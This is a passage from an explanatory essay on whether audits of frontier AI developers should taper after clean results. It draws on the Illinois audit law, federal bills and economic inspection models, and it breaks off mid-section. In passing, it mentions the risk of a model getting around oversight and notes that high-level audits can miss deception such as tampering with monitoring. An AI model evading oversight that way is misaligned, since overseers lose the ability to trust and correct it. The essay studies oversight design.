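# Should independent audits of frontier AI developers become less frequent as a clean record grows?

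## How frontier AI developers are audited today, and how often

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will look for dangerous abilities in their models and what they will do if they find them. In a compliance audit, an independent party checks whether a developer follows its own framework or a law. So far these audits have been voluntary and fairly rare. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for one every year, a requirement no other US state has.

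A developer that must be audited every year could be audited less often after several clean audits, meaning audits that took place and found no violation. Such a planned reduction is a taper. Audits cost money and take up the time of a small pool of experts, and in economic models of repeated inspection, a good record can sometimes partly replace an inspection. But a company that passes in 2028 may be training very different models, under different managers, by 2032. Whether a taper makes sense for AI depends first on what the audits examine and who sets their dates.

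### What a compliance audit examines

Most outside scrutiny of AI still consists of testing models, for example to find out whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack. Each result applies to one model in one configuration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and that few look at how the company itself manages risk.

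A compliance audit examines the company. The auditor checks whether staff carried out the risk assessments promised in the company's framework, who approved the release, whether the same rules applied to models used only in-house, and what happened after the last incident.

Frameworks tend to contain broad promises, and an auditor has to turn them into something checkable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives a mock example in which a developer promises that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) will stay accurate after the model's release. The company breaks this promise into controls, which are specific steps that either happened or did not: two named people monitor the safety case, product managers run a system for sorting user feedback, and staff review the list of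 threats every quarter and meet after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of these controls and notes any deviation.

How much the reviewer learns depends on the evidence. Organization charts and board minutes are easy to hand over, but they show only what a company intends. Approval emails and process documents show whether procedures exist, while staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish, show whether people follow them. System logs and direct access to models give the strongest evidence but carry the greatest risk of a leak.

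Brundage and colleagues have a good argument for taking the whole company as the unit. They describe four ways in which a correct finding about one component can mislead:

- A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may have looked at the best behaved.
- The settings around a model, such as its instructions, filters and tools, can change after the audit.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once someone connects it to other software and lets it work for hours.
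- A company can protect its public product well and leave its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, badly guarded.

They also want auditors to examine the developer's computing hardware and how the company allocates it, because an unannounced training run would show up there.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough to contain the risk. However much access the auditor has, a developer with a weak framework can still pass a compliance audit. A series of clean compliance audits is therefore evidence that a company keeps its promises, but much weaker evidence that its models are safe.

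### The Illinois mandate

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of this kind.

The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first meets this definition after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

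The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, Section 10. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework has to describe, among other things:

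- the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's abilities as dangerous,
- the safeguards it applies above them,
- the security of unreleased model weights,
- the response to safety incidents,
- the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Section 10 also requires a public report with each new model and forbids materially misleading statements about risk. The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. So as these sections are worded, the audit covers whether a developer follows its own plan for handling incidents, but not whether it told the state on time.

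Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still suspect that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. This matters for any plan to audit less often as a clean record grows, because the plan would rely on those findings.

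The Act gives the auditor unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, assess internal controls in detail, and disclose its own methods, staff and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

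Two details would complicate any use of the record. "Substantially complied" can describe a result between a pass and a fail, so someone would have to decide whether a report with three minor deviations counts as clean. The officials judging the record may also see only a redacted version.

The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts, or for leaving false information in it. Only the Attorney General can seek the larger fines, in court, for skipping the audit or breaking the framework. These reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. They are a smaller share for most companies that can afford to train a frontier model, because those companies earn a good deal more.

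The Act requires an audit every year, regardless of what earlier audits found. The only flexible date in Section 10 applies not to audits but to large developers' own summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must send these to the state every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer proposes in writing and the agency accepts. The agency could presumably agree to a slower schedule for a company it has come to trust, but the Act gives no criteria for doing so.

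There is time to decide whether a clean record should make audits less frequent, because if audits begin in 2028, no developer will have had three under this law before 2030. From January 2029, the agency must report on the Act every year and include any changes it recommends, such as a different audit schedule.

### California, New York and Europe

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require developers to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois also requires an audit, which has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as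 a difference between disclosure and verification, because the older laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally leave developers to assess themselves and publish the outcome.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they meet the AI Act, a developer may forgo independent outside evaluation of a new model if it can show that the model is similarly safe or safer than one already judged acceptable. This exemption depends on a technical comparison of the two models rather than on the developer's record, so even a company with a spotless history doesn't qualify if its new model is much more capable than the old one. The exemption also applies to model testing, not compliance audits.

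### The federal bill

Congress is considering a more demanding scheme. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft centers on independent verification organizations, which are federally licensed private auditors that large developers would have to hire. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reported that these audits would take place twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the two sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a bill in July. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

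The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two tiers. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed verifier to go beyond compliance and continuously assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

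Under its timing rule, the verifier decides how often to report, using professional judgment about the nature, severity and evolution of the risks, but has to report at least every six months. Between reports, a Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment to recheck earlier findings, see whether the developer had carried out corrective actions, or follow a significant change in risk, for instance after an incident or a major change to a model. If the verifier learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplemental report.

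The penalties can also be higher. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Illinois lets a developer comply through a designated federal law instead if, among other conditions, that law requires third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. A federal law that let audits become less frequent over time might not qualify.

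### Two proposals on timing

Homewood and colleagues compared three ways of scheduling voluntary reviews, writing before any state had mandated them. A company can commission reviews ad hoc, when it has the capacity. This is convenient, but the company may pick moments when it expects to look good, and outsiders cannot be sure that another review will ever come. Fixed intervals give outsiders a schedule they can rely on, although staff may behave better as the date approaches and relax afterwards. A company can also tie reviews to events such as a model release or a serious incident. If staff behave better around these reviews, that is useful, because the risk is high at those times. However, a review may delay a release, which companies will resist, and problems can grow unseen if no event occurs for a long time.

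Their advice has three levels of ambition. The minimalist company reviews ad hoc, while the more ambitious company and the comprehensive one both review every 12 months. They don't suggest more frequent reviews for the comprehensive company because the added benefit may not justify the added burden. They offer this as a judgment, not a measurement, and note that annual review is standard in many industries, so the 12-month interval rests partly on custom.

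Brundage and colleagues would set how often auditors review each part of a developer's work by how quickly that part is likely to change. Governance, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly, so they consider an in-depth review once or twice a year sufficient. Training runs, releases and incidents can each trigger a separate review. A deployed model's behavior and the settings around it may change at any time, so they want continuous automated monitoring of both. They warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks". They therefore want every finding to state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or be downgraded when those conditions change materially. They acknowledge that what counts as a material change is still unsettled.

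On this view, how long a clean audit remains good depends more on how quickly the audited subject changes than on how much time has passed. A finding that the safety team can really block a release might hold for a year, while a finding about the filters on a particular product might be out of date after the next update. They do not propose a taper, but if one fits their scheme, it is for the parts that change slowly. They say audit frequency should also depend on the impact on risk, the uncertainties and assumptions behind a claim, and the level of assurance, but they do not list the company's past results.

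### Assurance levels and costs

It is hard to decide how often to audit without also deciding how deeply. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | What the auditor works from | What can escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
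| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to one system, some internal documents, company statements mostly taken on trust | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
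| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus verified hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

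They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the cutting edge. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, with a few early examples such as the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment, and thought the two upper levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

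Illinois does not specify an assurance level. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The required report must assess internal controls across the company in detail, which looks closer to AAL-2 than to a three-week examination of one system. If so, an audit would cost about as much as the maximum fine for a first failure to have one. A developer might therefore lose no money by skipping its first audit, but the violation would be public because the developer would have no report to publish.

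Auditing every other year instead of every year would save a million dollars every two years, a small sum for a company with revenues above $500 million. The stronger argument for fewer audits is probably that auditors could spend the months saved on companies whose reliability is in doubt. Brundage and colleagues worry that the supply of qualified auditors may not grow quickly without a loss of quality.

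How much a clean record shows also depends on the audit's level. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor may well catch mistakes and sloppiness but is much less likely to catch fraud, so a long run of clean audits would do little to distinguish an honest developer from one that hides its violations well. A clean record at AAL-3 would be far stronger evidence, but auditing at that level is nearly continuous, so a taper would have to reduce the depth of the work rather than the frequency of visits.

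### Whether past findings affect the schedule

None of the three state laws, the federal bill or the two proposals on timing lengthens the interval between audits after clean results, though rules elsewhere in AI regulation may. The U.S. House of Representatives bill comes closest, but it mainly provides for more scrutiny after bad findings. The government may order an extra assessment to check that the developer has fixed what the verifier found. A verifier who had been reporting every two months might report less often after good findings, but only so far as those findings bear on the risks that the bill tells the verifier to weigh. The next report would still be due within six months, however long the clean record.

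## Using audit frequency itself as reward and penalty

Economists have studied audit schedules that depend on past findings since the early 1980s, mostly for taxes and pollution. They usually compare these schedules with random audits that ignore the record. Let p be the audit rate (the probability of an audit in a given period), b the amount a firm saves in one period by violating the rules, and f the fine for a violation that an audit finds. If audits find every violation, a firm that cares only about money complies when b ≤ pf. The lowest audit rate at which it complies is therefore p* = b/f, called the deterrence threshold. For example, a firm that saves $200 by violating and risks a $300 fine will comply only if the regulator audits it in at least two out of three periods.

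*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that Connecticut's environmental officials issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year but imposed a penalty in only 21 cases, at an average of $221. Firms still seemed to comply most of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed that they do so partly to avoid stricter treatment in later years.

### Sorting firms by their last audit

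Harrington built on a model of tax audits that Landsberger and Meilijson published in 1982. In their model, the tax authority audits taxpayers who passed their last audit at a lower rate than those who failed it, and each new audit result determines which rate applies next. *Dynamic history-dependent tax and environmental compliance monitoring of risk-averse firms* (Goldberg, Meilijson and Perlman, 2022) gives the main result, which is that when audits are very rare, this scheme brings in at least twice as much revenue as a single rate with the same number of audits.

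Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding tax avoidance*, added a third group, whose members face an audit every time. Taxpayers who fail an audit in the first group move to the second. There, passing an audit returns them to the first group, and failing one moves them to the third for good. Most taxpayers are in the second group, where audits are rare but one more offense brings permanent scrutiny. In theory, a tax authority with a fixed budget can use this scheme to bring evasion as close to zero as it likes, provided that taxpayers care enough about the future.

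A rule that never lets firms leave the third group also requires auditors who never make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that if audits sometimes wrongly find an honest firm in violation, every firm eventually lands in the third group and the regulator has to audit all of them all the time. Such a rule would be risky for frontier AI, where auditors will have to judge whether a developer "substantially complied" with promises that are often vague.

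Harrington's own model divides firms into two groups. The regulator audits the light group at rate p₁ and the heavy group at a higher rate p₂, and may also charge higher fines in the heavy group. A firm moves from the light group to the heavy group when an audit finds a violation. A clean audit in the heavy group returns it to the light group with positive probability u.

How a firm responds depends on b. If complying is cheap, it complies in both groups, and if complying is very expensive, it complies in neither. In between, it complies in the heavy group and violates in the light one. The limit for complying in the heavy group, in the form that Friesen (2001) derives in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, comes to

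b ≤ p₂f₂ + δp₂u(p₂f₂ − p₁f₁) / (1 − δ + δp₁)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the fines in the two groups, and δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's money is worth today. The first term is the expected fine. The second is the value of a chance to return to the light group, where violating costs less. Researchers who built on Harrington's work call this extra incentive "leverage".

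Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory version shows how large this effect can be. They set a 20 percent audit rate and a fine of 50 in the light group, and a 50 percent rate and a fine of 300 in the heavy group. A firm in the heavy group has a 90 percent chance of returning to the light group after a clean audit, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expected fine in the heavy group is 150, so a firm that saves 200 by violating would do so if only the fine mattered. But under the formula, a firm complies if violating would save it less than 352.5, so this firm complies. If the chance of return is only 10 percent, the limit drops to 172.5 and the same firm violates.

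Over the long run this firm spends about 31 percent of its time in the heavy group, and the regulator audits it in about 29 percent of periods. If the regulator made the same number of audits at random, even with the higher fine every time, the expected fine would be about 88 and the firm would never comply. Sorting therefore raises compliance from zero to 31 percent with the same number of audits. But the firm still violates whenever it is in the group for firms in good standing, which is 69 percent of the time.

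### A firm that always complies has nothing to lose

In the basic model, the light group is a reward because a firm that violates there expects to pay less in fines. Friesen shows that a firm that complies in both groups pays b every period, so its total cost is b/(1 − δ) in either group and demotion costs it nothing. To make such a firm comply in the light group, the expected fine there must by itself be at least b, as it would under random audits. Friesen concludes that sorting firms gives the regulator no advantage if the goal is full compliance.

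This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI. Friesen expects regulators to aim for full or nearly full compliance where a violation is very dangerous, as with toxic substances. A law about incidents that could kill more than 50 people presumably belongs in the same class, so regulators would not be satisfied with a developer that followed its catastrophic-risk framework 31 percent of the time.

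A newer result looks more favorable to a taper. Goldberg and colleagues modeled firms that dislike risk and fitted the model to US tax data from 2010. They found that in some cases the tax authority could improve compliance by halving the audit rate for firms that had passed their last audit and leaving it unchanged for the rest. In one version, for taxpayers with incomes of $200,000 to $500,000, the average audit rate fell from 2.28 to 1.76 percent, and the authority's loss per evader-type taxpayer fell from $10,600 to $8,300.

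These figures are the model's predictions, not measurements of what taxpayers did, and they vary a good deal. In the same version, the loss from taxpayers with incomes above $10 million rose from about $200,000 to $218,000. When the researchers assumed that incomes fluctuate more, it fell to $134,000 instead. The results also depend on the model's starting point, in which nobody complies fully under a single audit rate, so there is plenty of room to improve. If annual audits already kept a developer honest, halving their frequency could not make it more honest.

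### When the audit itself is a burden

The threat affects an honest firm if audits are a burden even for firms that pass. Suppose each audit costs the firm m in fees, staff time and disruption. An honest firm then expects to spend p₁m per period in the light group and p₂m in the heavy one. In each period in the heavy group, it has a probability p₂u of having a clean audit and returning to the light group.

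Let D be the total extra cost, in today's money, of being in the heavy group rather than the light one. It equals this period's difference plus the part that carries over to the next:

D = (p₂ − p₁)m + δ(1 − p₂u)D

Solving for D gives

D = (p₂ − p₁)m / (1 − δ + δp₂u)

Now take a firm in the light group that considers violating once. It gains b for certain. With probability p₁ an audit finds the violation, and the firm pays f now and bears the cost D from the next period on. It complies if

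b ≤ p₁(f + δD)

In the heavy group, the corresponding condition is b ≤ p₂(f + δuD), because a firm that fails an audit there loses its chance of returning. Both conditions must hold for the firm to comply all the time. If m is zero, so is D, and the fine is the only penalty.

This example uses round numbers. An audit costs the developer $1 million, close to the estimates for a moderately deep one, and the fine is $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation. The discount factor is 0.9. Developers in the heavy group have an audit every year, and those in the light group have one every three years on average, on dates they cannot predict. One clean audit returns a developer from the heavy group to the light group. Then D is about $0.67 million, and a developer in the light group is better off complying only if violating would save it less than about $0.53 million a year.

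| Arrangement (all figures are illustrations) | Complying pays if violating saves less than |
|---|---|
| Audit every year, no groups | $1.00 million a year |
| Audit one year in three at random, no groups | $0.33 million a year |
| Two groups, return after one clean audit | $0.53 million a year |
| The same two groups, but audits find only half of all violations | $0.27 million a year |
| Two groups, a one-in-nine chance of return after each clean audit | $1.33 million a year |

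Auditing a developer less often weakens deterrence, and the threat of a return to frequent audits offsets only part of that loss. If a regulator moves a developer from yearly audits to audits in one year out of three, and lets a demoted developer return to the lower rate after a single clean audit, the deterrent falls by almost half.

Slow forgiveness works better. With a one-in-nine chance of return, a demoted developer faces nine more annual audits on average, and the limit rises above what yearly audits achieve without groups. This is about the highest limit possible with these numbers. If return is even slower, a developer in the heavy group has too little prospect of leaving it, and the limit for that group starts to fall, dropping back to $1 million if return is impossible.

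The result also depends on audits being unpredictable. If the developer knows that the next audit is in 2031, it can violate the rules in 2029 and 2030 and return to compliance before the auditors arrive. This is less of a problem if auditors also examine the years they skipped. Cason and Gangadharan point out that this usually fails for pollution, because nobody can measure last year's emissions today. AI developers keep logs, approval emails and meeting records, so a later audit could still find an old violation. If such evidence always survived, the fine alone would deter violations that save up to about $0.83 million in the illustration, even with one audit in three years, but it would not undo harm that had already happened.

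### How small these sums are for a frontier developer

A saving of $0.53 million is about 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold. It is about 0.01 percent for a company with $5 billion in revenue, where the top tier of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would begin.

The gain from violating could easily exceed the limit. Suppose that skipping a promised risk assessment lets the $5 billion company release a model a week early, adding 1 percent to that week's sales. The gain is then about $0.96 million, nearly twice the limit. That figure is also invented, but the assumptions behind it aren't extreme.

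To deter a violation worth $10 million with the same schedule, the fine would have to be about $29 million, or the audit would have to cost the developer about $48 million. Raising the fine is better because each extra dollar raises the limit by 33 cents and costs honest developers nothing as long as audits are accurate. Each extra dollar of audit cost raises the limit by only 20 cents, and honest developers pay it every time they are audited. It is also perverse for a scheme to work better when audits cost developers more, since regulators and auditors should be trying to make audits cheaper.

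So fines and audit costs at roughly the present level cannot support a taper by themselves. A developer would need to have much more at stake, such as the loss of customers after a bad report or the risk that a government stops a release. The value of good standing, V, is the future profit a developer loses if an audit catches it, and D is only one part of V. Replacing D with a V of $100 million would raise the limit to about $30 million a year. Whether frontier developers stand to lose that much is an empirical question, and the audit schedule has little influence on the amount.

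### Moving firms into the heavy group at random

Friesen found a cheaper way to run two groups. In her model, the regulator never audits the light group. It moves firms into the heavy group by lottery, whatever their record, audits them there with some probability, and releases them after one clean audit. Firms in the light group violate freely, but they mostly do so in Harrington's model too, so audits of that group were not increasing compliance.

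The lottery can require far fewer audits than Harrington's scheme. Suppose the regulator accepts compliance 31 percent of the time from the same firm as before, which saves 200 by violating and faces a maximum fine of 300. Under Friesen's conditions, Harrington's scheme needs at least about 16 audits per 100 periods, and the lottery needs about 9.

But the lottery cannot achieve high compliance, because a firm must spend some time in the light group as its reward, and it violates while it is there. In this illustration, compliance cannot rise above about 68 percent, even if the regulator sends the firm back to the heavy group after a single period. Harrington's scheme can be used to target higher compliance. Friesen finds that neither scheme beats plain random audits at full compliance.

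For AI, a lottery of this kind would mean telling some developers that nobody will check on them until they are drawn. That could work only if the eventual audit covered the whole period since the last one, a condition that Friesen's model does not include. The idea that a developer can face a period of closer scrutiny without having done anything wrong is worth keeping, and a random draw is also harder to lobby against than an accusation.

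### When the regulator does not know what violating is worth

In Harrington's model, all firms are alike and the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results do not necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator cannot see their costs.

The two-group scheme can reduce overall compliance if the example above includes a second firm that saves only 50 by violating. Under random audits at 29 percent with a fine of 300, the expected fine is about 88, so this firm always complies. Under the two-group scheme, the expected fine in the light group is only 10, so the firm violates there and complies about 31 percent of the time. The first firm's compliance rises from zero to about 31 percent, but with equal numbers of both types, overall compliance falls from 50 percent to 31. Raising the fine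 in the light group to 300 would make the second firm comply there, but would not deter a firm that saves 70.

Regulators of frontier AI would have the same difficulty. A developer gains almost nothing by failing to name two people to monitor a safety case, but it may gain a great deal by releasing a model it promised to hold back. The gain also changes with competition, and the developer knows its size much better than the state does. A lower audit rate may still be enough to deter a developer from breaking promises when it has little to gain, but far too low for the promises it would gain most from breaking, which are probably the ones that matter most for safety.

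One partial answer is to sort firms by more than their record. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* (Coria and Zhang, 2015) proposes a scheme that also depends on whether a firm has adopted new technology. If the technology makes complying cheaper, adopting it gives the regulator information about b that a clean audit does not. An AI developer that had installed tamper-resistant logging might qualify for fewer audits for a similar reason.

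Friesen mentions another objection, which Harford and Harrington raised in 1991. Sorting firms into groups makes identical firms behave differently. Some spend heavily on cleaning up while others spend nothing, so the same total reduction in pollution costs more than it needs to. With AI, this unevenness is also a safety problem, because two equally dangerous models could get very different care depending on which group their developers were in.

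### Other explanations for compliance despite low fines

Harrington's model is one explanation for why firms comply when fines are low. Heyes describes a rival explanation, which he and Rickman developed in 1999 and call regulatory dealing. A regulator usually enforces several rules against the same company, and can overlook violations of one in exchange for compliance with another.

In Heyes's example, complying with each of two rules costs a firm 15, and the largest possible fine is 10 per violation. Even if the regulator punishes every violation, the firm prefers to break both rules and pay 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation when the firm obeys the other rule, the firm accepts, because it then pays 15 instead of 20, and compliance rises from zero to half. The deal backfires with a firm whose costs are below 10 for each rule, because that firm would have obeyed both and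 now obeys only one.

Under either theory, an outsider would see roughly the same pattern of many known violations, few fines and a fair amount of compliance. That pattern therefore cannot show that firms fear a move to a stricter group. Both theories also imply that private lawsuits can do harm, because a firm gains less from cooperating if it expects to be sued over a violation the regulator has chosen to forgive.

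Regulators tend to list a firm as compliant until someone proves otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. If figures like that are typical, some of the compliance that Harrington set out to explain never existed.

In an earlier model by Heyes, more frequent inspections can backfire because firms can spend money on making violations harder to find, for instance by setting up spotless areas for inspectors. Frequent inspections make this spending more worthwhile, while more thorough ones make it less so. By that logic, a developer that fails an audit should face a deeper one next time, with access to logs and staff that the last auditor did not have, and not just the same audit more often.

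## How trust can lead to neglect once audits fall off

In Harrington's model, a firm decides again in each period whether to comply, but much of what a compliance audit examines changes more slowly. A good security team or a working system for reporting incidents takes months to build, and a company that stops maintaining one may still pass an audit for a while. Some economic models include this delay, and in one, a firm makes no effort at all just after passing an inspection.

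### Trust between inspections

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models an inspector who decides from moment to moment whether to approve a firm. The inspector could be a donor paying out foreign aid or a company buying from a distant supplier. The firm earns money while it is approved and pays for any effort to keep its quality good. Quality is either good or bad, and it can change only when a shock arrives, which happens s times a year on average. After each shock, quality is good with a probability equal to the firm's effort at that moment, which lies between 0 and 1.

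The inspector sees neither the firm's effort nor its quality unless she pays for an inspection, which reveals quality exactly. She cannot fine the firm or commit to any future inspection or approval.

Trust here means the probability the inspector assigns to quality being good now, while reputation (R) is the probability that a firm complies whether or not anyone is watching. A clean inspection raises trust to 1 and a failed one lowers it to 0. Between inspections, trust changes at the rate s × (effort − trust), where effort is the level the inspector expects from the firm.

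An inspection costs a fixed sum, so it is not worth paying for when the inspector is almost sure what she would find. She approves the firm without checking when trust is high, refuses approval without checking when trust is low, and inspects only in between. Every inspection moves her trust to 1 or 0, so a period without inspections follows each one.

The firm makes no effort during the break after a clean inspection. Effort is worthwhile only if it improves the firm's quality at the next inspection, and a later shock may undo it, so the incentive grows as the inspection approaches. If effort were worthwhile at some point during the break, it would be even more so afterwards, and the firm would work at full strength from then on. But an inspector who expected this would not lose trust in the firm, so she would never inspect it, and the firm would have no reason to work. In the only consistent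 outcome, the firm makes no effort and the inspector, knowing this, trusts it a little less each day.

If the developer makes no effort and shocks arrive at an average rate of s per year, trust after t years is e^(−st), so it falls from 1 to a threshold x in −ln(x)/s years. For example, if inspections resume when trust reaches 0.8 and there is one shock every two years on average (s = 0.5), the break from inspections lasts 0.45 years, or about five months. By then, there is a one-in-five chance that quality has already gone bad, even though the latest inspection was clean.

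The length of the break depends heavily on s, the rate of shocks. With the same threshold, the break would last about 27 months if there were one shock every ten years, and about six weeks if there were two a year. If governance changes more slowly than a deployed model's settings, as Brundage and colleagues expect, s would differ greatly between parts of a single developer.

The same formula shows what a long gap between audits could do. If s is 0.5 and a firm makes no effort at all, the probability that its quality is still good is 61 percent after one year and 22 percent after three. (These are illustrations too, and a firm that knew the date of its next audit would start working again before it.)

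### Random checks after success, scheduled checks after failure

Once trust has fallen to the threshold, the inspector starts to inspect at random times, at a constant average rate. She cannot set a fixed date, because the firm would work just before it and the inspection would no longer be worth its cost. But if the firm were sure that no inspection was coming, it would slack, and inspecting would become worthwhile. So neither side can be sure what the other will do. The firm resumes some effort, which increases as trust declines, and trust falls ever more slowly toward a level it never reaches.

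After a failed inspection, the firm loses approval. The relationship may then end, because the firm won't work unless it expects an inspection, and the inspector won't inspect a firm that isn't working. It can also recover if each side expects the other to do its part. The firm then makes full effort, trust climbs from 0, and the inspector comes on a predictable date. Her visit can be predictable because the firm's work makes the inspection more useful to her by creating a real chance that it will change her decision. If she inspects when trust reaches 0.4, and s is again 0.5, the firm works for about a year before that visit and has a 40 percent chance of passing it.

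In this model, the firm works hardest after failing an inspection and least after passing one. The audit rate is zero just after a clean inspection and then constant. The break from audits is the same after the tenth clean inspection as after the first, so audits don't become steadily less frequent as the clean record grows.

Achim and Knoepfle point to similar patterns in practice. The US workplace safety agency leaves at least two years between inspections of the same site. Aid to Pakistan and Kenya went through cycles in which corruption rose, donors froze payments, governments reformed and aid resumed. These cases fit the model but do not test it. For example, an agency with few inspectors might leave two years between visits just to reach more sites.

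The model only partly fits frontier AI, because it leaves out fines, which Illinois relies on, and because the Act requires an audit every year, so officials cannot pause them. The neglect that Achim and Knoepfle describe would become a danger if a legislature replaced the yearly audit with a rule that let officials audit whenever they felt unsure. Officials would feel most confident just after a clean audit, and developers would know this.

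### Cheaper inspections can reduce effort

When inspections become cheaper, the inspector inspects more often, which gives the firm more reason to work at any given level of trust. But more frequent inspections also shorten the break, the period when the firm has approval and makes no effort. The break is part of the value of good standing, so shortening it gives the firm less to lose by failing. Achim and Knoepfle prove that this second effect can be larger than the first, and that cheaper inspections can then end the firm's effort altogether.

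The proof concerns firms for which approval is barely worth any effort. If approval is worth much more than the effort, the firm will still make the effort when the break is shorter. Most frontier developers are probably in that position, since being able to sell a model is worth far more to them than following a safety framework costs. Very expensive inspections are no better, because then the inspector never inspects and the firm never works. The result is a poor argument for keeping audits expensive, but it is a reason to check how making an audit cheaper changes the value of passing it.

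Achim and Knoepfle also find that letting the firm report on itself helps after a failure, because the firm regains approval sooner and the inspector wastes fewer visits. Trust stays at 0 until the firm announces that it has fixed the problem, and the inspector then comes at once. A firm with good quality wants that visit because it will win back approval. A firm with bad quality gains nothing from a false report, since the inspection would expose it immediately. It still makes some false reports in equilibrium, because if every report were true, the inspector would already know the answer and would have no reason to inspect.

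When trust is high, a developer's statement that all is well carries no information, even though this is when officials might most like to rely on it. The developer already has approval and wants to avoid inspections, so it would always send whichever message kept the inspector away. Under this model, a developer that failed an audit could usefully ask for a new one when it was ready, but one in good standing could not justify a longer gap between audits by vouching for itself.

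### What changes when the regulator can commit

If the inspector could commit to a policy in advance, the cycles would disappear in the long run. Achim and Knoepfle note that her best policy would then be either to inspect at a fixed rate forever, with the firm always working and always approved, or never to inspect or approve at all. Under the first policy, she would keep paying for inspections even though she already knew the firm was working. Without commitment, she would be tempted to skip each one, so an audit date set by statute is more dependable than an official's stated intention to audit.

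*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best inspection policy for a regulator who can commit to one and wants the firm to make full effort at all times. Quality changes much as before, except that even full effort cannot guarantee good quality. The regulator publishes every inspection result. There are no fines, and the firm's income is proportional to the public's belief that its quality is good.

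To derive the firm's incentive, let r be the interest rate and k the cost of full effort as a share of what a firm with a perfect public image earns.

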